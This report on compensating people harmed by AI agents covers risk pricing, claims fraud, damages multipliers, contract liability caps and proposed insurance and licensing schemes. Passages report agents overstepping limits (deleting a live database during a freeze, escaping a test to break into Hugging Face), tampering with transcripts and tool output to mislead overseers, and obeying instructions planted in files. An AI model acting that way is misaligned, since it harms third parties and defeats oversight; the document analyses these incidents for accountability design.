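An agent that plans to delete the archive can first ask the family for the lowest payment it would accept. Under the random-offer rule, the family does best by answering truthfully, so nobody has to check the figure. The method works as well for photographs as for C's index, provided the family understands it. It could also work for private messages if someone wanted permission to publish them.

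An agent can ask people in advance to name a price for a harm only if it expects to cause that harm and knows whom it will affect. For example, no one asks a pedestrian to name a price before an accident. People may also misjudge experiences they haven't had, such as months of pain or having colleagues read their messages.

Values declared in advance can cover accidents, but people are likely to set them too low for irreplaceable things, even when the premium matches the risk. Insurance is useful because it provides money when people need it most. C needs 50 to rebuild the index, but a family that has lost its photographs does not need money any more than it did before, so it has little reason to pay for a large payout, however much it valued them. Arlen similarly argues that a person without heirs would rather have a small sum while healthy than millions after dying.

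An injury could make extra money either more or less useful to the injured person. Someone who can no longer walk might spend it on basic mobility, whereas before the injury it would have bought only luxuries. That person would want insurance beyond their medical bills. But Arlen also cites evidence that serious workplace injuries make money less useful, which would lead people to buy less insurance than full compensation requires.

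### Pricing the risk

No payment after a death can compensate the victim, but people accept small risks of death for modest sums. As Arlen reports, Friedman explains that payment after a death fails because money is worthless to a dead person, not because life has infinite value. A finite sum would be enough if those who created a risk paid everyone exposed to it in advance.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would accept $640 to bear it. The operator would pay $6.4 million in total, and on average one person would die. The economist Kip Viscusi derived this $6.4 million estimate of the value of a life from the extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. Such estimates vary widely by job. Workers in high-risk jobs appear to value their lives at $1 million or less, and those in very safe jobs at perhaps $10 million or more.

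Paying everyone in advance would be impractical because courts would have to calculate the risks of countless activities and supervise payments to millions of people. Friedman suggested that healthy people could instead sell their right to any future award. In the example above, an investor might pay someone about $640 and collect $6.4 million if the operator's robot killed that person. The seller could enjoy the money while alive. Arlen doubts that such a market is feasible. The market would also give investors a financial interest in other people's deaths.

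The law professor Mark Geistfeld proposed a similar calculation for pain and suffering in 1995. Jurors would consider how much a reasonable person would have paid to remove the risk of the injury, and divide that sum by the probability of the injury:

award = price of removing the risk / probability of injury

If a reasonable person would pay $3 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of a broken wrist, the award for the pain of a broken wrist is $30,000 ($3 × 10,000). Claimants can't raise the award by exaggerating their pain, because it is based on the price of the risk rather than on their reports. But for the same reason, someone who is in pain for a year may receive no more than someone who recovers in a month.

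The method also needs a reliable estimate of the probability. If the risk was really one in 5,000, the same $3 implies an award of only $15,000. For a new kind of agent, perhaps nobody knows the probability to within a factor of two.

People may also want more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. If they would pay $3 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk but want $9 to accept it, the award is either $30,000 or $90,000, depending on which amount is used. An operator that has promised strangers they will be no worse off should use the higher figure. Arlen points to experimental evidence that awards can also depend on whether jurors think about restoring the victim to health or about how much money she would have wanted beforehand to accept the injury.

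Geistfeld objects that basing compensation on each victim's own willingness to pay is unfair in cases about defective products, because rich customers would receive more than poor ones who had paid the same price. Arlen notes that averaging customers' willingness to pay solves this problem. If one customer would pay $2 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk and another would pay $10, the average is $6, and either would receive $60,000 if injured.

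### Asking people who haven't been harmed

Wages put a price on workplace risks, but no market prices the loss of a photo archive. An adjudicator could survey users who haven't lost anything about what such a loss would be worth to them. Economists treat the answers as truthful only if respondents believe that their answers could affect what happens and that they would really pay or receive the amount in the question. Otherwise respondents have no reason to think carefully, or may answer just to express an opinion.

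The form of the question also affects whether users have a reason to answer truthfully. Horowitz and McConnell classify a single yes-or-no question as one that gives people a reason to answer honestly, but not a series of questions with changing amounts. For example, the adjudicator could ask users whether agents should be free to reorganise a store if each user received 20 a year and faced a 1% annual risk of losing their photographs. If the majority's answer decides the matter, a user who would need 15 to accept the risk should say yes and one who would need 25 should say no, because neither can change the 20 by lying. But if users expect a better offer after a refusal, even the user who needs only 15 has a reason to say no.

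The adjudicator can ask different groups about different amounts to estimate how many people would accept each one. If half would accept 20, a typical user values the archive at about 2,000 by Geistfeld's calculation. The adjudicator shouldn't ask claimants. They believe their answers matter, but mainly because a higher figure would increase their compensation.

Many economists use such surveys to value the environment, but the OECD reports that Jerry Hausman, also an economist, considers the method "hopeless". He argues that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", that hypothetical answers differ from real choices, and that people give similar figures for large and small changes. He also objects to the gap between what people say they would pay and what they say they would accept. These are serious problems for a survey about photographs, which most people have never tried to price.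 But without any figure, the adjudicator would have to pay nothing, which is almost certainly wrong. A rough survey could at least set a standard award, though it wouldn't measure a particular family's loss.

### Losses that no sum would cover

Some people say they would not accept any amount of compensation. In a national survey on safety by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, 81% of respondents gave this answer, and Horowitz and McConnell left the study out of their averages because the share was so high. Some respondents may have been rejecting the question or holding out for more, while others may have meant what they said.

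If they did mean it, an operator can't keep its promise to them by paying afterwards. This is the main argument for forbidding the action unless the harmed party consents. A related argument applies to deliberate harm even when the victim would accept money. Arlen reports that William Landes and Richard Posner argued that damages should exceed the injurer's gain where the two sides could easily have made a deal, so that nobody takes what they could have bought. An operator that gained 2,000 by deleting an archive would then owe more than 2,000 even if the loss was 500, so its agent would do better to ask first.

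The argument for pricing starts from risks that people already accept, such as driving to work or taking a dangerous job for higher pay, although few would agree to certain death at any price. A rule against every action that might kill someone would ban delivery vehicles, whether or not an agent drives them. If an action needed everyone's consent, one person could block something that benefited thousands by saying that no sum was enough, and nobody could prove that person insincere.

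Supporters of pricing can add that people gain from a system in which everyone may impose some risks. In Arlen's account, drivers' own freedom to drive compensates them in advance for the danger they face from others. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because a pedestrian exposes a delivery robot's operator to almost no danger in return and may never use the service.

The choice between requiring consent and pricing the risk depends largely on whether the agent knows whom it will harm and can ask them. An agent about to delete the only copy of a photo archive, or send private messages to a stranger, can usually ask easily. Requiring consent for these actions sacrifices little, and the adjudicator never has to guess what the photographs or messages were worth. A robot can't ask everyone it might hit, so pricing the risk is more reasonable in that case.

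This distinction is less clear when an operator repeats a small risk many times. If each delivery has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, 100 million deliveries will kill about ten people. The operator can predict the number of deaths but not who will die. A charge of $6.4 million a death would come to 64 cents a delivery, so the operator would have reason to spend up to 32 cents a delivery to halve the risk. A ban would prevent the deaths but also end the service. A charge alone would let a profitable operator continue however many people died, so a regulator might reasonably combine it with a limit on total risk.

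## Inflated claims and missing claims

A standard award for a lost photo archive reaches the right people only if everyone who lost one claims it and nobody else does. But people can invent a loss, exaggerate a real one, cause or fail to avoid one because somebody else will pay, or suffer one and never claim.

| Behaviour | Rules it defeats | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a loss | Flat payments to anyone who asks | Access logs, random audits with fines |
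| Exaggerating a loss | Paying whatever people report, auditing losses that nobody can measure | Flat payments, values declared in advance |
| Provoking a loss or failing to avoid it | Audits, since the loss is real | Paying no more than the loss, and less if the claimant could have avoided it |
| Not claiming | Charging the operator only for the claims that arrive | Paying without waiting for a claim, multiplying damages |

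The remedies can conflict. Fines and bonds that deter invented losses also discourage some honest people from claiming.

### Harm that claimants bring on themselves

Suppose an adjudicator ignores losses below 20 to save effort and pays losses of 20 or more in full. A, who has lost 10, could deliberately break another 10 worth of scripts and claim 20. A would then be fully compensated instead of bearing a loss of 10, and an auditor would confirm the whole claim. The adjudicator could remove this incentive by subtracting 20 from every loss instead, because claimants have no reason to enlarge a loss as long as their compensation rises by no more than the loss does.

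Declared values can break this condition. If C has declared that an index is worth 50 and no longer needs it, C profits when an agent deletes it. Some agents follow instructions they find in files, so C might only have to leave a note in the folder telling them to delete the index. The adjudicator can refuse to pay for harm that a claimant caused on purpose, but it needs evidence, such as the agent's logs and the file's history.

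Carelessness is more common than sabotage and harder to condemn. Suppose the agent warns B an hour before the reorganisation, and B could reschedule the overnight job at a cost of 2. If B expects full compensation of 30, B has no reason to reschedule. If the adjudicator pays only the 2 that rescheduling would have cost, B reschedules and is no worse off. Courts apply a similar rule when they refuse damages for losses that a victim could reasonably have avoided. The rule is fair only if B received the warning and could act on it. Otherwise an operator could send thousands of warnings and leave its victims to prevent the harm.

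### When exaggeration takes effort

Audit theory assumes an adjudicator can discover the truth at a cost. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) studies the reverse case, in which the person who knows the truth can disguise it at a cost. An adjudicator can use the cost of disguising the truth to keep people honest.

Suppose exaggerating a loss costs a claimant 0.40 per unit in time and forged documents. If the payment rises by 0.40 for each unit claimed, exaggerating brings no profit. The adjudicator could pay everyone 18 plus 0.40 per unit claimed, which gives A 22, B 30 and C 38. These payments are closer to the true losses than a flat 30, although C is 12 short. Lacker and Weinberg found that, for a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents falsification is constant over a lower range of outcomes and then rises by less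 than one for one.

Keith Crocker and John Morgan applied this approach to insurance in 1998, as Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner note in *Insurance Claims Fraud*. In Crocker and Morgan's version, the insurer knows that an accident happened but not how bad it was, and the best policy tolerates some exaggeration.

To see why, suppose small exaggerations are easy and larger ones are increasingly hard, so that exaggerating by e costs e²/40. If the adjudicator pays b per unit claimed, each user exaggerates by 20b, because beyond that point another unit costs more to fake than it brings in. The adjudicator also adds or subtracts a fixed sum, so that the three users are fully compensated on average after paying for their forgeries. The results are:

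| Payment per unit claimed | Exaggeration | Cost of forging per user | C's remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 8.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.9 saves 1.90 per user and leaves C only 2 short, which is easy to bear. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 saves 0.10 and adds 2 to a shortfall that is already large. The best rate is therefore somewhere in between, so everybody exaggerates a little.

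This rule leaves people worse off for being honest. At a rate of 0.5, B ends up with 30 after claiming 40 and paying for the forgery, but only 27.50 after claiming the true 30.

### When forging is nearly free

Suppose image editors and language models cut the cost of faking a unit of loss from 0.40 to 0.01. To keep forgery unprofitable, the adjudicator can then pay at most 0.01 more for each additional unit claimed. A would receive 29.80, B 30 and C 30.20, so all three would get nearly the same amount.

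If the adjudicator kept the old rate of 0.40, users would profit by 0.39 on every false unit they claimed. With a ceiling of 100, all three users would claim 100 and each receive 58. The operator would pay 174 for a harm of 90, and the claims would contain no information about how much each user had lost.

An adjudicator can avoid inflated claims by asking for evidence that the claimant doesn't produce. Anyone can now fake a photograph of a broken object or an invoice for repairs, but a claimant would find it much harder to fake a log held by another company or a bank's record of a payment to a contractor. The protection depends on how hard it is to fake the most difficult item that the adjudicator requires. But records like these may also be difficult for honest people to obtain, especially if their loss is small.

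### Evidence of padded claims

Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, used American car accident claims to test the theory's prediction that insurers pay less for each additional dollar claimed when an injury is easy to exaggerate. They analysed nearly 13,000 injury claims, according to the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. An extra dollar of claimed financial loss raised the payment for that loss by about 71 cents for sprains, which doctors find hard to verify, and by 78 cents for injuries such as fractures and burns. The increase was 71 cents when the claim included lost wages and 80 cents when it did not.

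Victims also receive money for pain and suffering, which usually rises with their financial losses. With this money included, each extra dollar of claimed financial loss raised the total payment by $1.02 for sprains and $1.54 for other injuries, so insurers had reduced the reward for exaggerating a sprain but not removed it.

*Study: Auto Insurers Underpay On Claims* (Hays, 2002) reports that an insurers' organisation denied that companies underpay deliberately. Crocker replied that he hadn't expected any insurer to admit it. The pattern could arise without a deliberate policy if claims staff found more exaggeration in sprain claims and cut those claims accordingly.

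Other studies look for exaggeration in the claims themselves. Many insurance policies have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer bears, and customers can recover it by inflating the bill. Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims*, examined claims made to twenty insurers in Quebec in 1992. People with high deductibles don't report small losses, which raises their average claim even if everyone is honest. To correct for this, Dionne and Gagné estimated the size below which people don't report a loss. Higher deductibles still went with larger reported losses, at least in accidents that involved no other vehicle and so probably had fewer witnesses.

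In an Insurance Research Council survey reported by Carrier Management (2013), 24% of Americans thought it acceptable to increase an insurance claim slightly to cover the deductible, down from 33% in 2002. Such surveys measure attitudes rather than behaviour, but a dislike of lying is unlikely to deter a claimant who feels entitled to the extra money.

*Collusion Between Retailers and Customers* (2026) investigates a less obvious kind of padding in Taiwan, where car owners often pay a deductible on every claim and their premiums rise with the number of claims but not with their size. Someone with two small accidents can save money by reporting them as a single large one. The best time to do so is the last month of the policy year, because insurers leave out that month's claims when they set the next premium.

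The study tested whether customers with the strongest reason to do this filed unusually often in that month, after accounting for factors such as their age and the car's. In 2010, the correlation was 0.54 among people who bought their insurance through car dealers with their own repair shops. It was 0.13 among the same insurer's other customers and 0.06 at an insurer that didn't use dealers, and neither of these two figures was clearly different from zero. By 2018, the first insurer had cut the dealers' share of its sales from about 37% to 20%, and dealers no longer made such behaviour more likely.

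Nobody checked whether individual claims were false. The study infers manipulation from the timing, so it must assume that genuine accidents don't cluster in the last month. The difference between sales channels supports this assumption, since dealers' customers have no obvious reason to crash at a different time of year. The difference also suggests that an adjudicator should consider who writes the repair bill. A contractor who rebuilds C's index could add unrelated work to the invoice, and C might not object.

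### Photographs and documents altered with AI

Insurers reported in 2026 that claimants were using AI to fabricate evidence. Aviva, a British insurer, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. The total was a record for Aviva, but it was also the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025. Aviva noticed a shift from staged collisions to exaggerated claims. It also noticed a growing number of AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, though LBC gives no count of these.

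Zurich UK found AI-generated evidence in one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. Zurich had detected 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million in twelve months, so one in five would be about 870 claims. TechRadar doesn't explain how Zurich determined that evidence was AI-generated.

Members of the Association of British Insurers (ABI) detected over 98,400 fraud-related claims in 2024, 12% more than in 2023, according to the ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*. Their total value rose only 2%, to £1.16 billion, so the average detected claim was smaller. Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* reports that exaggerated losses were the most common type, at £466 million. TechRadar puts fraudulent claims in 2025 at £1.34 billion. None of these industry totals separates claims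 that involved AI from the rest.

Verisk (2026), an American data company, surveyed 1,000 consumers and 300 insurance claims professionals. Of the consumers, 36% would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen a claim, even against the insurer's rules, as would 55% of the youngest adults. These alterations include harmless edits such as brightening a dark photograph, which about half of respondents considered acceptable. Only 15% considered it acceptable to exaggerate damage, and 13% to create images of damage that never happened. Among the claims professionals, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32% were very confident that they could identify a deepfake.

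Detected fraud is a poor measure of total fraud. If claimants file 1,000 false claims a year and an insurer's detection rate improves from 30% to 36%, detected fraud rises by a fifth although actual fraud has not changed. Forgeries good enough to pass never enter the figures, so detected fraud could fall while actual fraud was rising. Müller and colleagues note that people generally assume that undetected cases far outnumber detected ones. *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* cites an estimate that fraud and exaggeration accounted for 13% to 17% of all claims paid in 2012, but such estimates depend on judgements about claims that nobody proved false.

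The companies also have an interest in publicising fraud, because doing so may deter customers from cheating and gives insurers a reason to charge more or question more claims. Aviva bases its figures on its own analysis of its own data. Verisk sells fraud-detection tools, and Zurich worked with Quantexa, an analytics company. Their figures may well be accurate, but an adjudicator shouldn't use them to decide how many claims to distrust. It would get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its own claims, provided the auditors can recognise a forgery.

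### Honest claims that insurers contest

An insurer that suspects fraud can also refuse money to honest people. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2014) examines why insurers look for reasons to pay less even when they don't doubt the customer's honesty. An earlier version (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) describes a British traveller who missed a flight because traffic and bad weather delayed the taxi to the airport. The insurer refused to pay nearly £3,000 for the lost holiday because the policy covered delays only on scheduled public transport.

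Their explanation is that insurers can't commit to auditing claims. In the earlier example, where every claim was for 50 and an audit cost 8, fraud settled at around 16% of claims. Suppose audits also find small print that lets the insurer cut honest claims by an average of 10%. Auditing an honest claim then saves 5 and auditing a false one saves 50, so audits cover their cost once about 6.7% of claims are false. If the average cut is 16%, they cover their cost even when there is no fraud. Insurers therefore start auditing at a lower rate of fraud, and fraud settles there.

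In a competitive market, customers get some of this money back through lower premiums, and Bourgeon and Picard conclude that some nitpicking is good for customers. Their conclusion is the same if nitpicking makes people feel less guilty about cheating.

The argument doesn't apply to people harmed by a stranger's AI agent, because they pay no premium that could fall. It also fails if the auditor can commit to its audits. Bourgeon and Picard show that an insurer that can commit should never nitpick, and should ideally pay a bonus when an audit confirms a claim. An adjudicator with its own audit budget and a public draw is close to being able to commit, so it has no good reason to cut honest claims.

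Insurers may also hold back money for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Strategic Claim Payment Delays* (Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues, 2025) studied American property and casualty insurers that had unexpected catastrophe losses. These insurers then paid routine claims more slowly. Different staff generally handle those claims, so a backlog probably wasn't the cause. The tenth of insurers with the largest unexpected catastrophe losses paid 2.73% less of their routine losses in the same year than the tenth with the smallest. Financially weaker insurers delayed more, and denials followed a similar pattern. State penalties for late payment made no significant difference, but insurers that received more complaints slowed down less. The paper leaves open whether the delays were unlawful.

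An operator that handles claims against its own agent would have the same temptation, and it would be strongest after a large incident, when many people need money at once.

### Losses that nobody claims

Unclaimed losses usually leave no record, so researchers have to infer how many there are. *Modeling the 'Pseudodeductible' in Insurance Claims Decisions* studies homeowners who don't report losses that their insurance covers. It assumes that each homeowner has a private threshold, higher than the official deductible, and thinks losses below it aren't worth claiming.

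Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, used a reform of Chinese car insurance to estimate the effect of making claims more expensive. Before the reform, a driver with one claim in the previous year paid 10% more than a driver with none, and the reform raised the difference to 15%. Regions adopted the change at different times, so Li and Zheng could compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't, using data on more than 7 million policies.

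Claims for damage to other people fell by 28%. Li and Zheng attribute this fall to safer driving, because drivers have little choice about reporting such damage. Claims for damage to drivers' own cars fell by 52%, and small claims fell most. If safer driving reduced both kinds of accident equally, it explains 28 of the 52 percentage points, and the other 24 (46% of the fall) come from losses that drivers didn't report. On that assumption, drivers claimed only 48 of every 72 losses they would have claimed under the old rules. The missing third is in addition to any losses they were already leaving out.

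These drivers knew their insurer and gave up money their policies entitled them to. People harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was responsible or who operates it, and a small loss may not be worth the time it takes to claim. But most of them won't face a higher premium for claiming, which is what discouraged the Chinese drivers.

The decision to claim can be evidence of how much someone lost. Suppose filing costs 25 and an auditor puts a claimant's loss at 20. If the claimant couldn't have predicted that estimate, they probably wouldn't have filed over a loss of 20, so the true loss is probably higher. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, argues that a court should raise the award in such cases. But if claimants can predict the error, for example because they know that a faulty log makes their loss look larger than it was, their decision to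 file adds no evidence about the loss. Both predictable and unpredictable errors also encourage some people to bring baseless claims.

Inflated and missing claims can cancel each other out in the total. If A doesn't claim, B claims 30 and C claims 60, the operator pays 90, exactly the harm it caused. Its incentives are right, but A gets nothing and C gets 10 too much.

### Multiplying the damages

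When some harmed users don't file claims, the operator usually pays too little for the harm. Suppose an agent costs each of 100 users 30, and only 25 of them claim. The operator pays 750 for a harm of 3,000, so it won't spend 1,000 on a safeguard that would have prevented all of it.

Economists' standard remedy is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay them. If one user in four claims, the operator pays 120 per claim instead of 30. The total comes to 3,000, so the safeguard is worth buying.

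If claimants keep the full 120, the other problems in this area get worse. A user who loses 30 and receives 120 has a good reason to provoke the agent. With a fine of 50, the adjudicator would have to audit 71% of these claims to deter invented losses, up from 37.5%. More people would also claim. If 50 people claimed and the multiplier stayed at four, the operator would pay 6,000.

Polinsky and Che's proposal to separate what the operator pays from what victims receive avoids this. The operator pays 120 per claim, the claimant receives 30, and the other 90 goes into a fund. The fund would then hold 2,250, which is what the 75 silent users lost, and the adjudicator could spend it on finding and paying them. However, the operator and a claimant could settle privately for 60, which would leave both better off and the fund with nothing from that claim. The adjudicator would need to know about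 such settlements and charge the operator for them as well.

The multiplier also has to be based on the share of the total loss that people claim, not the share of people who claim. Suppose 50 users each lose 10 and 50 each lose 50, for a total of 3,000. Five of the first group and 45 of the second claim their full losses, which add up to 2,300. Because half of all users claimed, a multiplier based on the number of claimants would double the damages and charge the operator 4,600. The correct multiplier is 3,000 divided by 2,300, or about 1.3.

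An AI agent's logs may list every account it touched, whereas with car accidents or pollution, nobody may know how many victims didn't claim. The adjudicator can use the logs to contact a random sample of those who didn't claim, measure their losses and charge the operator for the estimated total. The adjudicator could also pay small standard sums to everyone on the list without waiting for claims. The operator often holds these logs and would save money by losing them, so the adjudicator should apply a high multiplier whenever they are missing.

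## Designs for claims against AI agents

In late 2026, contracts limited what many claimants could recover, and operators often held the evidence. Two designs from that year address parts of the problem. One pays users automatically when an agent breaks a promise, and the other lets people pay to support or stop an agent.

### Contracts, refunds and a lawsuit

Many businesses run agents on a model rented from a developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying substitutes. A customer who pays 2 a month and loses an index worth 50 could therefore recover at most 24, and perhaps nothing.

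An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* had the same twelve-month limit, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The current version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The site's automated summary of that version gives the same limit. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, limit a claim to the greater of $100 or six months' payments.

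These limits apply only to people who accepted the contract. A, B and C did not, so they could claim their full losses from the operator under ordinary law. OpenAI's older terms also require customers to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party makes a claim over an application they built. An operator could therefore owe A, B and C full compensation but usually recover no more than a year's fees from the developer. This gives the operator a strong reason to dispute the losses they report.

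Some customers depend on a company's goodwill for compensation. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund. Hua and colleagues point out that the company was not obliged to pay it. A refund also covers only what the customer paid for the service, which may be far less than the database was worth.

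An agent may even damage the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It found that agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts and had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

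European law will soon give some claimants better access to evidence. The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

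However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers destroyed data only if nobody used the data professionally. This excludes the businesses in the data store. The family that lost its photographs might benefit, although national law would decide whether sentimental value counts. The presumption concerns the defect, so claimants still have to prove how much they lost.

Public authorities can act without waiting for a claim. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack over two and a half days.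 The state wants court orders, the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

None of these remedies depends on what Hugging Face or anyone else lost. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted 700 each, one per agent, they would come to $3.5 million. Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to get compensation.

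California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says nobody knows the true extent of the violations because OpenAI lacks transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But OpenAI describes its own investigation as extensive and transparent in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the case yet.

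### Proving that an agent broke a promise

Hua and colleagues propose *verifiable agent insurance*, in which an operator backs specific promises about its agent with money held in advance. It works as follows:

1. **Promise.** The operator makes a promise that a program can check, for example that its agent will email only people on an approved list. It also names a payout for breaking the promise, such as 0.1 ether, a digital currency.
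2. **Reserve.** The operator deposits money, say 1 ether, in a smart contract, which is a program on a public blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. The contract stores a digital fingerprint of the promise, so the operator can't change it later.
3. **Signed records.** While the agent works, recording software logs each tool call, meaning each time the agent uses another program, and each permission the user gives. After every entry, it signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. It can also sign an announcement before each call, so that the operator can't run a call and leave it out.
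4. **Claim and bond.** A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and deposits a bond.
5. **Verifier.** The operator has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. The verifier compares the log with the fingerprints and runs the program that tests the promise.
6. **Payout.** If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If it didn't, the operator keeps the bond.

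An operator that sends no log, or an altered one, loses the case, which removes the advantage it would usually have from holding the evidence. Recording takes less than 80 milliseconds per tool call and costs under one cent per session, and the verifier can check a log of 10,000 entries in 0.3 seconds.

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Agents in τ³-bench handle customer service for airlines and shops, and agents in ClawsBench do office work. The researchers then changed the software around the agents in τ³-bench and ClawsBench so that it recorded information such as a customer's consent in a fixed format instead of leaving it in the conversation.

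| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from ordinary records | Detected from structured records | False alarms, ordinary records | False alarms, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested | 16 of 194 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

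The totals for structured records include AgentDojo's results from ordinary records. AgentDojo also raises the overall detection rates above what most users should expect. Its promises were lists of permitted recipients, and an attack that sends money or data to a stranger clearly breaks such a list. A typical customer service rule requires the agent to get the customer's agreement before changing an order, and ordinary records don't show whether the agent did so. Even with structured records, the system missed two violations in five.

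The correct answers are uncertain. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, a majority vote of three language models determined which runs were counted as containing a violation. The results matched human reviewers' judgments on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

### The same payout for every loss

The bond has to deter users from filing claims at random in the hope that the verifier wrongly upholds them. Suppose the payout is 100 and the verifier upholds 7.4% of claims against agents that kept their promises. A bond of 8 is then enough to make such claims unprofitable, because the expected gain is 7.40 and the expected loss is about 7.41. If the verifier upholds 79.8% of genuine claims, honest claimants lose only about 1.6 on average to the bond.

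Users who know what causes false alarms could trigger them on purpose and collect the payout. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system counted this as a violation because her address wasn't on the structured list.

Hua and colleagues also accept claims from users who trick an agent into breaking a promise, because they think the agent should follow its rules even when tricked. This makes sense as a reward for finding security flaws, but it pays people for provoking harm. The scheme limits payouts to one per promise in each session, but a user can open another session and claim again.

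The operator sets the payout before anyone knows the loss, so this scheme also pays a flat amount. Hua and colleagues criticise current contracts because compensation may not match the customer's loss. Their own scheme has the same problem, since it proves that an agent broke a promise but does not measure the loss.

In one real incident they discuss, an agent sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after he had asked for about $320. A promise to keep payments below a limit could have caught this, but the payout would have been the same if the agent had exceeded the limit by a dollar. The record contains the amount sent, so an operator could instead promise to repay whatever the agent overspent. However, a record that an agent deleted C's index doesn't contain the index's value. The verifier could establish the deletion, but an adjudicator would then need another mechanism to decide how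 much to pay.

Hua and colleagues describe a related system, Recourse, in which operators specify in advance how to repair any damage. Repair avoids the valuation problem for losses like C's index, but repairs must be programmed separately for each tool the agent uses.

The reserve also limits compensation. A reserve of 1 ether covers ten payouts of 0.1, so if one fault affects 100 users, 90 have to wait until somebody adds money. An operator that knows how to trigger a violation could file claims through its own sessions and empty the reserve before its customers file. Hua and colleagues note that such a withdrawal would be public and damage the operator's reputation.

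Only a registered party to a session can file a claim. A, B and C took no part in the session where the agent reorganised the store, and Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's tests, so the scheme would pay none of them, even if its records were perfect. An operator could perhaps register the owner of a shared store as a claimant on behalf of its users, but the operator would have to know in advance which systems its agent might damage.

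### Paying to support or stop an agent

*Resourced Authority*, by Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, gives people other than the operator a say before the agent acts. In each period, the people it affects pay into one of two pools, one for letting the agent run and the other for stopping it. Only verified humans hold the currency they pay with. The system takes the square root of each payment, adds up the roots in each pool and squares the total:

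strength of a pool = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The agent may start if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough to keep it running. The system then issues a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the hardware stops the agent once it has used that amount.

In the paper's example, five supporters pay 4 each, for a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, and one objector pays 36, for a strength of 36. The rule is meant to favour broad support over wealth, so the agent runs even though the objector paid more than the supporters combined. But if the payments match what people stand to gain or lose, running the agent causes a net loss of 16.

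The rule can also stop a worthwhile action. Suppose the data store's operator pays 100 to support the reorganisation, and A, B and C pay 10, 30 and 50 to stop it. The opposition has a strength of about 247 against the operator's 100, so the reorganisation doesn't happen, even though its benefits exceed its costs. If the operator could split its 100 equally among three people, the strength of its support would rise to 300. The paper therefore relies on some outside system to verify identities and prevent collusion.

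If the agent runs and harms someone, the operator loses a bond, which the harmed objectors share. The paper suggests dividing it in proportion to each objector's harm, as determined by an independent assessment. A bond of 90 would pay A, B and C exactly what they lost. A bond of 45 would cover half of each loss, while a bond of 180 would pay double and give them a reason to hope for harm.

Someone would have to set the bond equal to the total harm before the harm occurred. As long as the agent stays within its licence, the operator owes nothing beyond the bond, so the bond is another liability cap. Anyone who didn't object, including supporters, gets nothing if they are later harmed.

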